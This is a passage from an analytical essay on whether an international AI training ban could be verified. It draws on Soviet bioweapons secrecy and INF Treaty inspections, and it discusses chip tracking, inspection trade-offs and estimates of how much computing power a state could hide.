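Biopreparat had a believable cover, because factories use much the same equipment to make vaccines and germ weapons. The Soviet authorities also guarded the programme more closely than their nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks only a few people on the General Staff knew it existed when the leadership decided to expand it.

Western governments had largely stopped looking for germ-warfare programmes. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move to other work. Davis blames a belief that only nuclear weapons really mattered. This supports one of Dodge and Hochberg's objections to arms control in general, that a country which keeps its word gradually loses its understanding of the weapons it gave up. An AI ban that closed American laboratories could likewise erode the expertise needed to recognise a Chinese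 violation.

Very few insiders talked. If only 1,000 of the programme's staff understood its purpose, one defection in the 15 years after Biopreparat's creation would mean that each had roughly a 1 in 15,000 chance of defecting in any given year. The earlier example of an illegal training run at an American company assumed a chance of 1 in 100. Both numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a democracy could rely much less on whistleblowers in a closed country than at home.

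The Soviet programme is a better precedent for concealment than for gaining power. It did not save the Soviet Union, and a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Secrecy would also limit the benefits of an AI programme. A government could use a hidden system for espionage or weapons design, but it could not spread the system through thousands of ordinary firms without someone noticing, so it would miss most of the economic growth that Ding expects from a general-purpose technology.

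### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty nobody enforced

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what inspections can do. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692. Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and visited former bases at short notice. They also kept permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

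The inspections worked well for 13 years, but they ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled, and could not stop a government from cheating after that. American officials say that Russia began testing a forbidden missile later that decade. They accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The Versailles Treaty barred Germany from having chemical weapons after the First World War, yet in the 1920s German troops joined the Soviet army in chemical-warfare exercises at a test site on the Volga. Dodge and Hochberg cite this case because other governments knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to stop it.

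The Western response to Biopreparat was mild too. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection and did not raise the subject. Britain and the United States formally protested the following May, but in private. Bush had good reasons for caution, since Germany's future was at stake and Gorbachev was losing power at home. A president who caught China cheating on an AI agreement would probably also be in the middle of another important negotiation.

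### Whether democracies keep their promises better

Dodge and Hochberg take it as obvious that democracies obey treaties and autocracies cheat. Research on military alliances is less clear. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance commitments in wartime. A year later, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued that democracies were actually less reliable allies, partly because changes of government bring in leaders with different priorities. Both studies are about public promises to help a friend in a war, so they offer only weak guidance on secret promises of restraint towards a rival. (An ally also finds out at once when nobody turns up.)

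The record on biological weapons looks worse for autocracies. The United States kept the main promise of the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union broke it and Iraq built up its own programme after the convention opened for signature. But these are only three countries. The United States also gave up little by complying, because its officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use, which almost nobody in Washington believes about AI.

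Even a free press doesn't prevent secret programmes. The US National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records for years before the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. A democracy might therefore cheat on a ban too, though its cheating would probably come out sooner than an autocracy's.

### What an inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) offers an explanation for why states so rarely accept inspections, even if inspections work. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack. An agreement can work only if some level of inspection would reveal cheating without leaving the inspected state dangerously exposed, and often no such level exists.

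After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed to go almost anywhere to find hidden weapons, including places that mattered to the survival of Saddam Hussein's government. The government's fear of spying was justified, because American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, as newspapers revealed in 1999.

The INF Treaty largely avoided the problem by banning a whole class of missile. The two governments had little reason to protect the secrets of missiles they were about to destroy. The factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray just enough of the missile to tell the two apart.

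AI makes the trade-off harder because the information that proves compliance is often valuable in itself. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to check that a run was legal also learns how the laboratory trains its models. If the same data centre serves the armed forces, its records might reveal military plans. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

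### What inspectors of AI would watch

Inspectors would start with AI chips, which can't be grown from a small stored sample as the material for a germ weapon can. Chip production has bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt chip production.

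Inspectors could compare the activity and power use of a data centre's chips with the work the operator declared. Satellite images and electricity records would help them look for large undeclared sites. They could also interview staff and encourage them to report violations.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise these methods into six layers, each of which could eventually provide evidence of compliance without the others:

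- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by each government

The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the first three need much more research before they could withstand a government determined to defeat them. This is a problem for anyone worried about autocracies, because two of the last three depend on people disclosing what they know, and the Soviet programme's staff rarely did so.

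### Whether a slowdown could be checked today

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, such as one to pool resources for a shared project, but not yet rules about what data centres compute, which a training cap would require. They think such rules could become verifiable within about five years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme involves installing special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check each side's records without showing them to the other.

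They reach this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training can spread across many small sites, that better methods rapidly reduce the computation needed, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that the agreement must still cover. However, they doubt that anyone could verify detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Five years of work would improve the prospects there only from "very limited" to "limited". Trump and Xi's commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions, the one limit on autonomy that both leaders have endorsed, falls in or near that category and so may be among the hardest to verify.

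*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is somewhat more hopeful about the near term. It agrees that most of the technology needs years of work, but argues that governments could often use physical access instead, by sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras. It also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because several modest sites may be able to train one model together.

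The most optimistic case is AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), published in August after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to help develop the tools for an international slowdown. It argues that no new technology is necessary. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and computing records. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors could spot a forbidden training run or banned automated AI research.

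Sceptics object that neither government would expose its companies' secrets in this way, and that the technology for checking compliance without revealing those secrets is not yet reliable against a hostile state. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal most of the secrets anyway, and compares the plan to the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. That comparison understates how much the plan would expose, because nuclear inspectors counted weapons without reading the designs, whereas inspectors inside a laboratory would see nearly everything.

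These disagreements are mostly about how much each government would be willing to show.

| Source | What a government would have to reveal | When a limit on training could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | As little as possible, even at secret sites | After up to five years of serious work |
| Baker and colleagues | Confidential records, checked mostly by machines | Some assurance soon, much more after further research |
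| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | More physical access where the technology is missing | Soon, with enough political will |
| AI Frontiers | Almost everything inside the leading laboratories | Now |

A frightening accident might persuade both governments to accept the bottom row for a while, but either government seems very unlikely to accept it for decades at a laboratory that also served its army. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore too quick to call verification almost impossible, but they are right that a rival's reluctance to admit inspectors is a real obstacle.

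### How much computing power could stay hidden

Inspecting declared laboratories would not reveal undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the weakest part of any verification system, and they use public data to estimate how large it could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5 percent of the world total, unaccounted for.

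That million is a rough upper limit, because most of those chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has tried to identify, and governments could demand sales records that Epoch AI never saw. If governments could find 98.5 percent of chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, they would miss about 300,000 of the same total. Those 300,000 chips would still have several times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre if they were as powerful as H100s and in one place.

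The chips would probably be spread across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out that a government could hide sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. The range is very uncertain because the evidence on detection comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

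A hidden site of that size would matter. The times below assume, as before, that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that all the chips work together without losing efficiency.

| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

The smaller site could exceed the institute's proposed cap in just over a day, but would take years to reach the much higher limit that Aguirre suggests. It would have about 1/87 of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025, but under a ban it might not face a competitor like OpenAI.

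If inspectors tracked every new chip, a secret programme would have to rely on the chips it held back at the start, which would wear out and become outdated. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, faced no such limit and kept growing. Better training methods could partly offset the decline by getting more from the same chips, so the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft would also help limit a secret programme.

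An autocracy therefore seems able to run a secret state programme under a training cap, though probably on a much smaller scale than its open AI industry today. Whether the programme could produce a decisive advantage depends on how quickly the other side would notice and respond, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse.

### When private leakage looks like cheating by the state

A country that suspects cheating can badly misread what it sees, as the Soviet Union did with the United States. In 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American germ-weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the American programme was continuing. According to the Soviet account, Washington had closed its own laboratories but quietly moved the work to private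 companies and universities.

The story was false, but the United States had helped to make it believable by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s which implied that it had a secret germ-weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Some Soviet officials probably believed the story, while others, who had better intelligence, may simply have found it useful for winning money and support.

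Under an AI ban, a similar accusation would be harder to dismiss, because some American companies and individuals really would be breaking the law. If the FBI found an illegal training run at a company that also supplied the Pentagon, American officials might see an embarrassing enforcement failure, but Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon had known. Any who already wanted to leave the agreement would have an excuse. The same could happen in reverse if a Chinese city protected a local laboratory without Beijing's knowledge.

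This gives democracies a reason to reduce leakage even when it helps them. In the extended two-country example, leakage put the democracy ahead by 3.2, while a secret programme gave the autocracy 10. If the leakage made such a programme 32 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would cancel the gain. The danger would be greater if the autocracy withdrew openly and built without a limit on size.

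A government could make the accusation less convincing by prosecuting serious offenders in open court and letting foreign inspectors examine the seized chips. The agreement could also set limits on the private violations each side would tolerate and on how long a government may take to act after learning of a large one. Without such terms, Beijing could take a sensible decision by Washington to ignore shopkeepers who use illegal agents to order stock as proof that Washington had never intended to enforce the ban.
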